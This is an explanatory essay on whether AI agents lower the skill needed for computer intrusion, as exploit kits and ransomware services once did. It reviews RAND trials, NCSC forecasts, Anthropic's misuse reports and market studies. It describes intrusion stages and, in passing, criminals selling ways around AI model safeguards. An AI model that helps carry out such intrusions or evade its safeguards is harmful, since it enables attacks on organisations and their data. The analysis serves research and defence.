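# Do AI agents lower the skill needed for computer intrusion, as crime-as-a-service did?

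## What a skill floor is and how an intrusion is put together

A computer intrusion is entry into a computer or network without the owner's permission, usually to steal data, spy or extort money. The skill floor is the least technical skill needed to complete one. Since the 1980s that floor has tended to fall, because people who could build attack tools gave or sold them to people who could not. AI agents may now be lowering it further, without attackers needing a criminal supplier. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running tools, reading the results and correcting itself.

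People who follow the subject commonly use the term "skill floor". Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) opens with researchers' long-standing warning that agents could "lower the skill floor for offensive cyber operations". Some writers instead describe AI as raising the floor, as in an opinion piece at SC Media, a trade publication for security staff, where the phrase means that the weakest attackers become more capable. Both phrases describe a drop in the skill an attacker needs.

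### The steps of an intrusion

Intrusions for profit follow a fairly regular order. The criminal chooses a target, gets in, spreads through the network, steals or encrypts data and collects a payment, and has to avoid arrest throughout. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, sets out this sequence.

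According to the NCSC, criminals gain most of their initial access opportunistically. They scan the internet for machines with known, unpatched weaknesses or buy stolen passwords in bulk, and only afterwards pick out the organisations likely to pay. Targeting one company in advance brings far less return. Getting in usually takes little ingenuity. The white paper attributes most ransomware incidents to poor upkeep, such as unpatched devices and weak passwords.

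The first machine is rarely worth much, so attackers move on to others in the same network, which practitioners call lateral movement. *The Malware as a Service ecosystem* (Patsakis, Arroyo and Casino, 2024) describes how ransomware crews at this stage gain higher privileges, secure a way back in, work towards the important servers and destroy the backups. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts the victim's files so that the criminal can sell the key. Many crews copy the files first and threaten to publish them, and some no longer encrypt files at all.

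Patsakis and colleagues also distinguish automated ransomware, which follows a fixed script and encrypts whatever it reaches, from human-operated ransomware, in which a person looks for the most important assets and changes course when the defenders respond. Unlike a fixed script, an agent could, in principle, adapt in the same way.

Someone then has to estimate what the victim can afford, often from the victim's stolen financial records, negotiate the ransom, and prove that the decryption works. If the victim pays, the criminal still has to convert the cryptocurrency into money he can spend without being traced by the police, a step known as cash-out. The NCSC describes the rate at which victims pay as "quite low".

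Other accounts of an attack stop before the attacker collects any money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, gives one such account. As reproduced by ASIS International, an association of security managers, its list runs from reconnaissance and the search for weaknesses, through building and executing the attack, to keeping access and carrying out the objective. A spy is finished at that point, but a thief still has to get paid. The difference affects the skill floor, because the floor for a whole intrusion depends on the hardest step that a person can't skip, buy or hand to someone else. For a thief, that step could be laundering the ransom rather than entering the network.

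### Buying the steps one at a time

Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools, infrastructure and support to other criminals. Specialists sell single steps of an attack. The NCSC notes that a different criminal can perform each function in a ransomware attack and sell the result to the next, although a crew with enough skills may perform several itself.

An exploit kit, such as Blackhole, is rented software that automatically attacks visitors' browsers and installs the customer's malware. A ransomware affiliate breaks into networks and extorts victims using ransomware supplied by others, such as LockBit, in return for a share of the ransom. An initial access broker gains entry to networks, checks which ones belong to businesses worth attacking, and sells the access. These trades supply one another. Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), a threat assessment by the European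 Union's police agency, describes brokers who use exploit kits on unpatched systems and then sell the access.

Much of this is cheap. In 2023 the NCSC found that stolen logins for most services sold for under $100, and that password-stealing malware cost hundreds to thousands of dollars a month. Brokers charged thousands of dollars for access to a company they had vetted. One seller offered the source code of the Dharma ransomware family for as little as $2,000. The NCSC judged that writing ransomware is not technically challenging, which would explain the low price.

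A buyer can replace skill with money, but money is not always enough. The NCSC observes that less skilled groups, which tend to buy ransomware outright, often lack the connections to join more profitable arrangements. A newcomer has to find sellers, convince them that he is competent and not working for the police, and avoid being cheated. Forums provide some of these introductions. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes them as the main way in for aspiring cybercriminals, offering tutorials, recruitment and vetting in a market where Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands during 2025. A person with a subscription to a commercial AI agent needs no such introduction, which is one reason to doubt that agents are just another criminal service for sale.

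### How the skill came to be for sale

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the 1980s and early 1990s as a period of individual experiment. A tiny number of fairly skilled people met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and tried to break into corporate and government networks, often with surprising success. Attacks were few, and each took real commitment.

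The World Wide Web brought many more people into hacking. Hughes and colleagues compare the larger communities of the 1990s to a craft with apprentices. An elite wrote the tools, and beginners ran them with little understanding of how they worked, though some learned as they went. The elite called these beginners "script kiddies", or "skids".

In his July 2026 essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Bruce Schneier uses the same contrast to distinguish skill from ability, which people once had no reason to tell apart. In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a United States Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier regards that claim as part truth and part bravado, but any such attack would have relied on the seven members' own knowledge. The script kiddies had the ability to do damage without the skill. Schneier argues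 that the number of potential attackers grew as their borrowed tools spread.

Customer support turned borrowing into an industry. The tools criminals sold were hard to use, and Hughes and colleagues describe how a secondary market grew up in helping buyers configure and run them. As the tools became better and more standard, sellers found it more profitable to package the tool with the labour and sell access to both, so customers no longer had to master the tool. From the 2000s onward, some forms of cybercrime needed only a few low-paid employees with almost no technical skill, while others split into separate trades. By 2014, according to ITPro's *Crime-as-a-Service lowers entry barriers to cybercrime world*, Europol was warning that criminals were developing sophisticated products and selling them to the less experienced.

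The skill became concentrated among the suppliers, who still had to write the malware and keep the servers running. Police could therefore target those suppliers, and Britain's National Crime Agency says in the NCSC white paper that it focuses on the people at the top of the chain and on the services that many criminals share. An AI agent's supplier, by contrast, is usually a lawful company that wants no part in the crime. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its maker's control, there may be no supplier to monitor the customer.

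### Advice and delegation

Hughes and colleagues recount that programmers first used chatbots in place of cheat sheets and question-and-answer sites, asking a question, copying the reply and running it themselves. Agents came from two further developments. Developers trained models to produce calls to functions, such as reading or writing a file, alongside ordinary text. They also built software that detects these calls, carries them out and returns the results to the model. An agent is a model and this software running in a loop.

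Many agents work through the command line, the text interface in which a user types instructions to a computer. *Terminal Agents*, a survey of these systems by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), includes the loop in its definition. Running commands must be the main way the work moves forward, and the outputs, errors and logs must shape what the system does next. A program that writes code once and never runs it does not qualify. The abilities the survey lists for a competent agent include checking whether a step has worked, diagnosing a failure, and trying again using what it has read.

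A harmless example shows how much this changes for the user. Suppose a woman who has never administered a computer wants to run a web server, the program that delivers web pages, on her own machine. She asks a chatbot for instructions and types the command it gives her. The server stops and displays several lines of error messages, one of which says that an address is already in use. She has to recognize that this line is the important one and report it to the chatbot. The chatbot may tell her to find out which other program is using the address, which she also doesn't know how to do. If the instructions were written for a different version of the software, she gets a new error and has to ask again. She may give up even if all the chatbot's answers were correct.

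If she uses an agent, she asks it for a working web server. The agent runs the start command, reads the log, finds the conflict, moves the server to a free address, starts it again and requests a page to check that it loads. She may never learn that there was a conflict.

This is delegation, in which a person gives an agent a goal and leaves the technical steps to it. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, made the same distinction in a report on criminal misuse of its products, writing that AI models now perform sophisticated attacks, "not just advise on how to carry them out".

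Users can delegate more or less of the work to an AI tool. Hughes and colleagues distinguish "vibe coding", in which the user describes what she wants and gives little thought to how the code is built, from "vibe engineering", in which an experienced user steers the tool through small steps. Even users who delegate the most still have some work to do. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave an agent simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge, and still had to step in when a process hung. They add that some non-technical people may find it daunting to install the agent, though a chatbot can help with that. AI companies also try to limit misuse with safeguards (refusals, filters and account bans), which an attacker has to get past or avoid.

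### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI is lowering the skill floor are often making three claims at once. They mean that novices (people without training or experience in breaking into computer systems) can now do more, that more novices attack, and that more harm results. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a tool and what similar people achieve without it. A study of whether AI gives novices uplift should ideally assign access at random, since people who seek out AI may differ from those who do not. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran such a trial at RAND with 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. They reported results for novices and technical people separately, and found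 uplift that was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

That trial tested the chatbots of 2025. Sperisen and colleagues later gave an agent the same capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice targets where finding a hidden token proves the break-in succeeded. It solved every one in under an hour. The researchers operated the agent themselves rather than running a second trial, and the models were newer as well as more independent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from delegation. The targets also had no defenders to notice the attack and respond.

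Whether more novices attack depends on how many people attempt intrusions and how skilled they are. No laboratory trial can answer this, because people who could break in may not want to or may fear prison. Hughes and colleagues point out that newcomers to the cybercrime underground value the company and sense of identity as much as the knowledge, which suggests that better instruction alone will not produce recruits. Showing that more novices attack requires counts of attackers by skill level, starting before agents arrived, from a source whose coverage has stayed the same.

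Such counts are hard to get. Hughes and colleagues draw on a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages covering over 15 years, but it includes only people who post. In 2026 Anthropic published a scoring system for accounts that misuse its models, in which Claude grades the user's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. This is close to the measurement needed, but a company can grade only its own customers. Evidence from victims is also limited. The NCSC considers it often impossible to attribute an incident to a single actor when several criminals have each sold a part of it. Competent work by an agent may also look similar whether an expert or a novice set the goal.

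Evidence for the claim about harm has to cover victims, payments and disruption, and give some reason to think that AI caused the increase. The basic figures are already poor. Counts of ransomware victims often come from the websites where gangs publish stolen data, and the NCSC warns that victims who paid do not appear there and that some gangs have no such site. Harm could also rise with no new novices if experienced criminals used agents to attack more companies, or stay flat while novices multiplied if most of them failed or never got paid.

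The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in their attacks. It left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*. To settle the question, researchers would need evidence such as losses that rose only where agents became available, or a good number of cases in which investigators could show that the attacker would have failed without an agent.

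## Three answers and the points on which they part

Such evidence is scarce, so much of the debate about the skill floor rests on argument from what writers think crime-as-a-service did to the attacker population and what they think still stops a beginner. Some hold that agents do what the services did and go further. Academics at three British universities reply that ready-made tools had already removed most of the need for skill. Officials at Britain's cyber security agency have generally taken a position in between, expecting skilled criminals to gain first and novices to get whatever those criminals choose to sell.

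### Ability without skill

Schneier argues that AI is widening the gap between skill and ability faster than the borrowed tools of script kiddies did. He accepts that every model works better for a skilled attacker. But he says today's models need little direction to enter a network, steal data and deploy ransomware, so a person with no skill can do what used to take years to learn.

Schneier then argues that any doctor could poison someone without leaving a trace and any bridge engineer knows where to place explosives, yet such crimes are rare. He attributes this to their long training, which also instils a moral code. People who get the ability from a machine skip the training and don't acquire the moral code. They often belong to no profession and follow no professional rules. If he is right, agents will change what kind of people become attackers, as well as how many there are.

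The analogy fits medicine better than hacking. The hackers of L0pht needed no licence, and Hughes and colleagues describe an early underground that valued both technical mastery and anti-authoritarian politics. Many people who acquired the skill used it to break into networks. Winter, a commenter on Schneier's blog, suggested another reason why murderous doctors are rare: qualifying takes so long that people with poor impulse control look for an easier route. This explanation applies more easily to hacking. Months of study would deter someone who is angry with his employer this week, whatever his morals, but an AI agent would remove the need for that study.

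Agents also differ from the services in that they can write exploit code on request and run it. An exploit kit contains only attacks that somebody else has finished, so a customer whose targets are immune to all of them has to wait for the seller to add another. Sperisen and colleagues similarly note that script kiddies could not exploit even a publicly known weakness until a better programmer had written the code. The RAND researchers, whose agent had solved challenges that people using chatbots could not, infer that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

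An agent may replace the seller's help desk too. A customer who got an error message had to reach the seller, wait for an answer and hope that the seller was honest. An agent reads the message and tries something else. This argument follows from the history that Hughes and colleagues describe, although they do not draw this conclusion.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, make a similar argument in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. They conclude that what now separates low-risk from high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", by which they mean setting up a model to find a way in, explore the network and decide what to take, linking these stages by itself. Traditionally, they write, only the most technically skilled attackers could work across every stage. They also report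 that the banned users moved towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled.

However, orchestration may itself be a form of skill. The attacker whom the analysts rated most dangerous was running an espionage campaign, and had connected an agent to security-testing tools and built software that let it work alone for long stretches. Few novices could have done that, so the case is better evidence that a capable operator can now do the work of a team. But ordinary commercial agents already include some of this software, so the objection may weaken as they improve.

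The Anthropic argument has a second difficulty. Guru and colleagues say that their risk scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. They designed the scoring to register an inexperienced user who means no harm and produces a working exploit by accident while experimenting with an agent. Such a user has ability without skill in Schneier's sense, but is not an attacker. All three works are more persuasive about what people could do than about how many will want to do it.

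They also provide little evidence about whether extra attackers would succeed. Another commenter on Schneier's blog objected that even an enormous increase in script kiddies would not matter, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. The argument is good for people who run identical scripts. It is weaker for agents, which can try something different after each failure, but it still holds wherever the owner has fixed the vulnerability. Sperisen and colleagues concede that AI may also be helping defenders, and that tests of attack alone do not measure this.

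### Little floor left to lower

Hughes and colleagues begin by pointing out that most cybercrime required little skill even before generative AI. Scripts, website templates and exploits circulate in the underground, and sellers often give them away once they become less effective. A novice can therefore use AI to make a new tool, which he will have to debug, or get an old one that other people have already used and that is often cheaper. If a beginner without an agent already has working scripts, the agent adds less than a comparison with a beginner who has no tools would suggest.

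The pattern of successful attacks gives this some support. According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), a news report on the British agency's figures, most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials and tricking people. If familiar methods still work, criminals have limited reason to pay for better ones.

Hughes and colleagues also make an economic argument, treating criminal groups as small technology start-ups that rarely invent anything. Universities, security companies and governments find new kinds of vulnerability, while criminals are good at adapting mature products and making money from them. These groups work under worse conditions than lawful start-ups because they have no outside investors, their rivals cheat, police arrest their staff, and legitimate companies hire away their talent. Most of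 their experiments fail before they reach any scale.

They therefore distrust laboratory demonstrations as a guide to what criminals will do. Their example is Rowhammer, an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Researchers have shown that it works, but criminals hardly use it because they have simpler ways to get what they want. An agent that performs well for experienced researchers might likewise be of little use to a criminal business.

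Deskilling is the process by which work that once took craft becomes routine. In the paper's history, crime-as-a-service replaced a culture of individual mastery with a more commercial one, and left many workers underpaid, bored and overworked. Technical skill kept its prestige but lost much of its practical importance. Coding is a fairly marginal skill compared with the tedious work that limits many criminal businesses, such as keeping servers running, dealing with customers and cashing out while the police and hosting companies try to make all of it harder.

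To show where skill fits, Hughes and colleagues borrow a six-part model of how a criminal use of technology grows. The right conditions have to exist, and criminals have to overcome barriers to entry, find a way to expand, and deal with the bottlenecks that expansion brings. Defenders also have to be absent or ineffective. Eventually the business reaches saturation, when too many criminals compete for the same victims or resources. Lack of skill is one of the barriers to entry. A tool that removes that barrier leaves the other five parts in place, though it may bring on saturation sooner.

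Finally, the paper argues that beginners also come to the forums for the community, so an AI hacking tutor offers them only part of what they want. Forum members also earn respect through skill, and they do not yet agree whether using AI counts as cheating.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a 2026 announcement of the study, sums up the view as evolution rather than revolution, with the message to industry "don't panic yet". The researchers see a more immediate danger in companies and members of the public adopting badly secured AI systems, which criminals could then attack with little effort or skill. The skill needed for intrusion depends on the targets as well as the attackers, so careless adoption of AI could lower it even if no criminal used an agent. The announcement also raises the possibility that forum members who fear losing their day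 jobs in IT could turn to more crime. AI would then increase the number of attackers by giving them a motive, and many of the newcomers would be skilled.

### The Stand-Alone Complex and vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues describe two imagined futures that mark the upper and lower limits of what AI might do to the criminal economy. They do not predict either one.

The "Stand-Alone Complex" is the upper-limit scenario, in which someone packages the functions of a criminal group into largely autonomous software, a "crime-gang-in-a-box", and sells it on forums as a source of passive income. One buyer could then do what used to take several specialised businesses. The name comes from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*, in which waves of crime seem to arise from nowhere in a networked society.

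People would still have work in this future, partly because improvised tools break and partly because the police and technology companies respond. Much of it would be low-grade maintenance. Owners of these systems would fight over infected machines, servers, payment channels and customers, and the authors expect this competition to grow fiercer as automation lets everyone expand. They also expect individual hackers to regain prestige, now for their skill in managing AI systems.

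"Vibercrime" is the lower limit, a deliberately faintly ridiculous word meant to suggest how shabby most cybercrime is. Criminals adopt AI piecemeal for coding and routine administration, while the main business models stay the same. Skilled programmers save some time but lose part of it checking the AI's code. One programmer might maintain many more projects and work for several gangs at once. The barrier to entry might fall far enough to bring in more people with little skill, who would flood the market with poor products that they do not understand and that are full of security holes.

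So novices would need less skill even in the milder scenario, "vibercrime". The two scenarios differ over what happens to the criminal industry afterwards. The description of vibercrime is not entirely consistent. The authors say in one place that the organisation of cybercrime would stay largely as it is, and in another that far fewer people would be needed to start and expand a criminal enterprise, which would be a considerable change. They judge that the evidence so far points to an intensification of crime-as-a-service rather than a break with it.

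Much of their case concerns cybercrime in general, including advertising fraud, fake social media accounts and romance scams, in which nobody breaks into a network. Technical skill may well be marginal in those crimes, but that doesn't show it is marginal for an intruder who has to move through a company's network while its staff try to stop him. Ready-made scripts are also least useful at that stage, since every network is different.

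The argument about community has a similar weakness. A person who gets everything he needs from an agent has no reason to join a forum, where the researchers could have observed him. They reply that anyone who could succeed repeatedly would have gained status or money by advertising it, which is plausible, but they concede that the most effective users might prefer to keep quiet, which is also plausible.

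The point Hughes and colleagues make about tedious work could weaken their argument. If administration and cashing out are the real obstacles, software that takes over administration removes more of the difficulty than software that writes exploits. They recognise this, noting that lawful companies are putting much of their AI effort into such tasks and that criminals could use the resulting products. Income is also irrelevant to attackers who only want to destroy something, and Schneier seems to have them most in mind.

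### Experts and sellers gain first

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment, is a clear official statement of the view that AI favours people who already have skill. The agency expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit in advanced operations, because others lacked the money, training data and expertise. Most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. Skilled criminals would focus on getting round those models' safeguards and then sell AI-enabled tools "as a service". Those services would make novices, hackers for hire and hacktivists (people who attack for a political cause) somewhat more capable.

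This is the arrangement Europol described in 2014, with AI tools as the new product. It still depends on skilled suppliers, whom the police could arrest. The sellers the NCSC describes could also assemble the gang in a box, so the more extreme of the academics' two scenarios is compatible with the official view.

The agency expected novices to improve "from a low base", and only in opportunistic information gathering and disruptive operations, a list that omits extortion. A beginner can improve a great deal from a low base and still be unable to finish an intrusion, so large gains for novices don't necessarily mean that intrusion requires less skill.

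Officials had earlier emphasized the gains to unskilled attackers. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, from January 2024, compared the expected gains of three groups of attackers and gave the least skilled the largest gains in reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The accompanying announcement, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, described AI as lowering the barrier to entry for novice criminals. Anyone can therefore quote the agency in support of Schneier. The difference in emphasis comes partly from the tasks considered. A chatbot that writes a convincing email helps a poor writer more than a good one, but writing an email is very different from controlling a network.

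In its 2025 assessment, the agency also judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would have to stay involved. On 1 December 2026 it published a blog post entitled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest practice network built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. The forecast concerned hostile attackers, not a government test, so it may still technically hold. But the official case that novices depend on experts rested partly on the need for an expert to supervise the attack, and that need now looks smaller.

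The forecasts of November 2026 are more urgent and mostly concern the volume of attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, that attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a vast scale. Horne did not think AI had created new ways to attack, and officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that software makers were discovering. The agency also thought it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, forecasts that by the same year attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale.

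Experienced criminals and states with better tools could produce all of the predicted attacks without any novices joining them. Constantin quotes the agency as "almost certain" that AI will act as a "force multiplier", which, taken literally, means it would most help attackers who are already the most capable.

The official argument is weakest in assuming that novices will need a seller. Novices who can subscribe to a capable agent need a criminal intermediary only if its safeguards block their requests, so the seller's main product is a way around those safeguards. If the safeguards fail, or if a good enough open-weight model is free to download, novices can do without the seller, and the official view becomes the same as Schneier's. Such sellers have also been hard to find. Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware for sale with AI built into it, and the apparent makers of one notorious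 criminal chatbot admitted that free alternatives were at least as good.

The reasoning also has a gap, because agents could help experts more than novices and still lower the minimum skill needed for an intrusion. Suppose an agent lets an experienced criminal attack ten companies in the time he used to need for one, and lets a beginner who couldn't break into anything get into a single neglected server. The expert has gained far more, but the minimum skill has still fallen because the beginner can now carry out an intrusion.

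### Five disputed questions

The first disagreement is over what services such as exploit kits and affiliate programmes did to the attacker population. Schneier treats each new tool as adding to the number of potential attackers, while Hughes and colleagues put more weight on how the services reorganised the work. The precedent supports Schneier only if the services brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out. If they mainly gave existing offenders better equipment, agents could do the same.

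A separate question is what novices can do with agents. Sperisen and colleagues think capture-the-flag challenges may soon be too easy to distinguish one system from another. They want tests in which defenders notice the attack and fight back, though these would cost more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. The academics' argument is a reason for such tests to also compare novices who have an agent with novices who have the scripts and forum advice already available to them. A trial that gives the second group only a search engine may exaggerate what the agent contributes.

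It is harder to establish whether novices are using agents to attack, because the people who disagree about it are looking at different evidence, and their observations could all be accurate. Guru and colleagues describe customers whom Anthropic caught, and report low- and mid-skilled users attempting live operations. The academics study forum members, and find beginners complaining that the tools still require expertise. The British agency examines incidents afterwards, when it may be impossible to judge the attacker's skill.

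People also disagree about which steps stay hard. The academics think the obstacles are mostly commercial, because an agent that breaks into a network has not yet earned anyone any money. The NCSC expected advanced operations to keep needing skilled people, but the recent tests make that less likely. Guru and colleagues found that relatively few attackers used AI to move around inside a network, which could mean that the work is still difficult or that most attackers never got that far. Which steps matter also depends on the attacker's motive, because a vandal does not need to negotiate a ransom or launder money.

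The last dispute is over whether anyone can reverse the change, and Schneier thinks no one can. He considers small open models, especially several working together, as good as the leading companies' products, and expects people to pass them around as they once did hacking tools. He thinks having commercial models report malicious requests to the police would delay this by a few months at best. He also argues that developers cannot remove the dangerous knowledge, because repairing a flaw takes the same knowledge as exploiting it.

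Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful about safeguards. They describe forum members who struggle to get around the restrictions on mainstream models and find downloadable models slower and much less useful. Both accounts may prove right at different times, if open models improve enough to do what only the restricted ones can do now.

Defenders could also raise the skill an intrusion requires by fixing the neglected systems that low-skilled attackers depend on. Martin reports that the NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own the network and can monitor and change it. The agency adds that they must invest in using that advantage, but its own review describes years in which many organisations did not install available patches.

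## What exploit kits changed about who could attack

Exploit kits, which researchers studied closely during the 2010s, are a good test of whether criminal services created new attackers or gave existing ones better equipment. To infect a stranger's computer through a web page, somebody has to find a flaw in the browser or in an add-on such as Flash or Java, write code that exploits it reliably, and keep changing that code so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. The kit's author did this work for all the customers.

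### What the customer still had to do

The customer supplied the visitors and the malware, as Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012) explain in *Manufacturing Compromise*. Visitors usually came from hacked legitimate websites, which redirected them to the kit without their knowledge. The kit examined each visitor's browser, chose an attack to match it and, if the attack worked, installed the customer's malware. The customer then controlled the computer but still had to make money from it, for example by stealing banking passwords or selling fake antivirus software. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected 9–14% of visitors, so a customer needed many visitors.

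The first kits came as software that customers had to install on their own server. For Team Cymru's *A Criminal Perspective on Exploit Packs* (2011), researchers set up more than 40 kits. Few came with instructions, and some took a lot of trial and error. Only about 30% of attempts infected the test machine, even though the researchers had deliberately filled it with outdated software. Kit authors in 2005 had little patience with customers who couldn't run a server. By 2011, according to Team Cymru, they wanted to sell to "non-technical fraudsters", who were happy to rent a kit that someone else had set up. Anyone with basic experience of the internet could use a working kit's control panel. The Blackhole kit's attacks were almost identical to those of its rivals, and the researchers attributed its popularity to a better-designed control panel.

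Renting also relieved customers of much of the tedious maintenance that Hughes and colleagues consider a greater obstacle than coding. Blackhole's author provided a ready-made server, registered its web addresses and updated the attacks. This was valuable because Grier and colleagues estimate that the domains hosting such attacks stayed active for a median of only 2.5 hours.

Other services bought visitor traffic from website owners, in one case for $0.80 to $3 per thousand visits, and sold the resulting infections to customers who provided only the malware. Since malware was also for sale, by 2012 a criminal could in principle pay for every technical step needed to infect home computers.

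However, customers who rented a kit had to trust the seller. Team Cymru found that the owner of a kit called Incognito could secretly keep a share of each customer's visitors. In the researchers' test, the customer's statistics page showed eight visits when there had been eleven. A customer who rented because he didn't understand the technology would have had trouble noticing.

Exploit kits also automated only a small part of what intruders do. They infected whoever happened to visit a malicious web page, and the attackers didn't need to move through a company's network afterwards. An agent that can move through a network supplies a skill that exploit kits never did.

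### How much malware the kits spread

Grier and colleagues measured the market in the spring of 2012. They received about 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous sites, and took more from a public list of sites using Blackhole or another kit, Phoenix. They collected over 10,000 distinct programs that these sites tried to install, ran each one in a sealed environment, and grouped them by behaviour. Analysts then identified the groups. The programs belonged to 32 prominent malware families, compared with six in the researchers' collection of email attachments and six in their collection of pirated software.

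The paper attributes 29% of the malicious addresses to Blackhole, though its detailed breakdown gives that figure as a share of the domains that hosted the final attack. The 29% may be too low, because almost half of those domains only delivered a program file, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit had been involved. Blackhole accounted for more than half of the domains that they could link to a kit.

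Other estimates are higher. Group-IB, a security firm that helped Russian police investigate Blackhole, attributes 40% of infections worldwide to its author's tools. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats a claim that Blackhole accounted for 95% of the malicious addresses that researchers found in the second half of 2011. These figures cover different periods and don't all count the same thing. Grier and colleagues' estimate is the easiest to assess because they describe how they collected and classified their data.

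The results also suggest that Blackhole had many separate customers. Most domains running a kit (77%) installed a single family of malware, yet Blackhole installed far more varieties overall than any other kit, probably because each customer chose which program to spread. By contrast, 92% of Incognito's domains delivered the same password-stealing program, SpyEye. But the malware isn't evidence of a customer's skill, because an expert and a beginner could both have bought SpyEye.

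### Prices and customers

In January 2013, a licence for the Blackhole exploit kit cost $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year, according to journalist Brian Krebs's website, KrebsOnSecurity. Customers who wanted the developer to host the kit paid $200 a week or $500 a month. A free copy had been circulating since May 2011, according to Schneier on Security's *Blackhole Exploit Kit* (2011). Criminals still kept paying for more than two years, which suggests that they valued the updates and hosting more than the code.

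The usual figure for Blackhole's customers is "more than 1,000", which KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported from Group-IB along with an income of $50,000 a month for the kit's author. The count is rather loose, because Group-IB also says he had more than 1,000 "clients and partners" among his chat contacts and may be describing the same people. The income points to a smaller number of customers at any one time. At the prices above, $50,000 a month would come from 400 customers with annual licences or 100 renting a hosted kit by the month, and fewer if he also earned money from other products. Unless he had large expenses that the income figure leaves out, the 1,000 probably includes everyone who had ever bought from him.

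One of those other products was the Cool Exploit Kit, which cost $10,000 a month. Group-IB says it was unavailable to beginners, and Kafeine, a French researcher who tracked the kits, believed that only two gangs used it. Kafeine also noticed that new attacks tended to reach Blackhole only after researchers had publicly identified them in Cool, so the customers who paid more tended to get them first.

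Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, compared the price of renting an exploit kit with that of buying exploits outright, using data from a Russian forum from 2010 to 2017 that included 38 packages containing 89 exploits. Packages sold outright cost about $3,000 on average and up to $8,000, and most contained only one exploit. The median kit rental was $400 and typically included about seven exploits. Kit rents fell over the period, and Allodi concluded that such "consumer" services were becoming easier to obtain.

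Exploits from cheaper packages were more likely to appear in the security company Symantec's records of large-scale attacks. This fits the idea that low prices spread attacks more widely, but the study covered only six kits and shows only a correlation. It also can't distinguish new attackers from established ones, who may respond to lower prices by renting for longer or attacking more people.

Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity in Russian hacking communities before the forum's administrators granted access. They had introduced checks on new members after Russian police arrested a prominent member in 2013, and had relaxed them somewhat by 2017. A beginner who could afford $400 might still have lacked the language or the reputation to find a seller there.

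### Which services were really commodities

*Plug and Prey* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) examined which parts of a cybercrime a person could buy from a stranger. It focused on commodities, meaning standard products for which one seller is as good as another. Such products should sell well on anonymous online markets, where the site holds the buyer's payment until delivery and customers leave reviews. The study used data from 2011 to 2017 on eight of these markets, including Silk Road and AlphaBay. It classified about 44,000 listings with software and counted reviews as a minimum estimate of sales.

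Goods and services that criminals could use in their own businesses brought in at least $8 million over the whole period, and about $2 million in 2016. More than 90% of the money came from "cash-out", a broad category dominated by stolen payment-card details that also included guides to making money and services for exchanging bitcoin. Malware brought in about $58,000, networks of hijacked computers about $47,000 and exploits less than $18,000. The researchers found nothing on sale for three components, including customer support for dealing with victims and the code that banking malware inserts into a bank's web pages.

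Even where something was for sale, the choice was often narrow. Two brands of ransomware dominated the malware listings, and most of the exploits were cheap and ordinary. Van Wegberg and colleagues contrast these small sums with the FBI's estimate that ransomware earned over $1 billion in 2016. They argue that if newcomers could have bought all the parts of such a lucrative business, sales of those parts should have risen much faster. They conclude that "entry barriers for would-be criminal entrepreneurs remain".

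The study is weaker evidence about exploit kits. It acknowledges that subscriptions and affiliate programmes don't suit anonymous markets, and that criminals largely traded them elsewhere. Blackhole's author reportedly earned more in one month than exploit listings on all eight markets did in about six years. So the low sales of exploits don't show that few people wanted kits. The argument from ransomware profits has the same problem, since newcomers may have bought what they needed elsewhere. The study does show that a person with no criminal contacts could not simply order a complete attack from one of these markets.

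### After Blackhole and Angler

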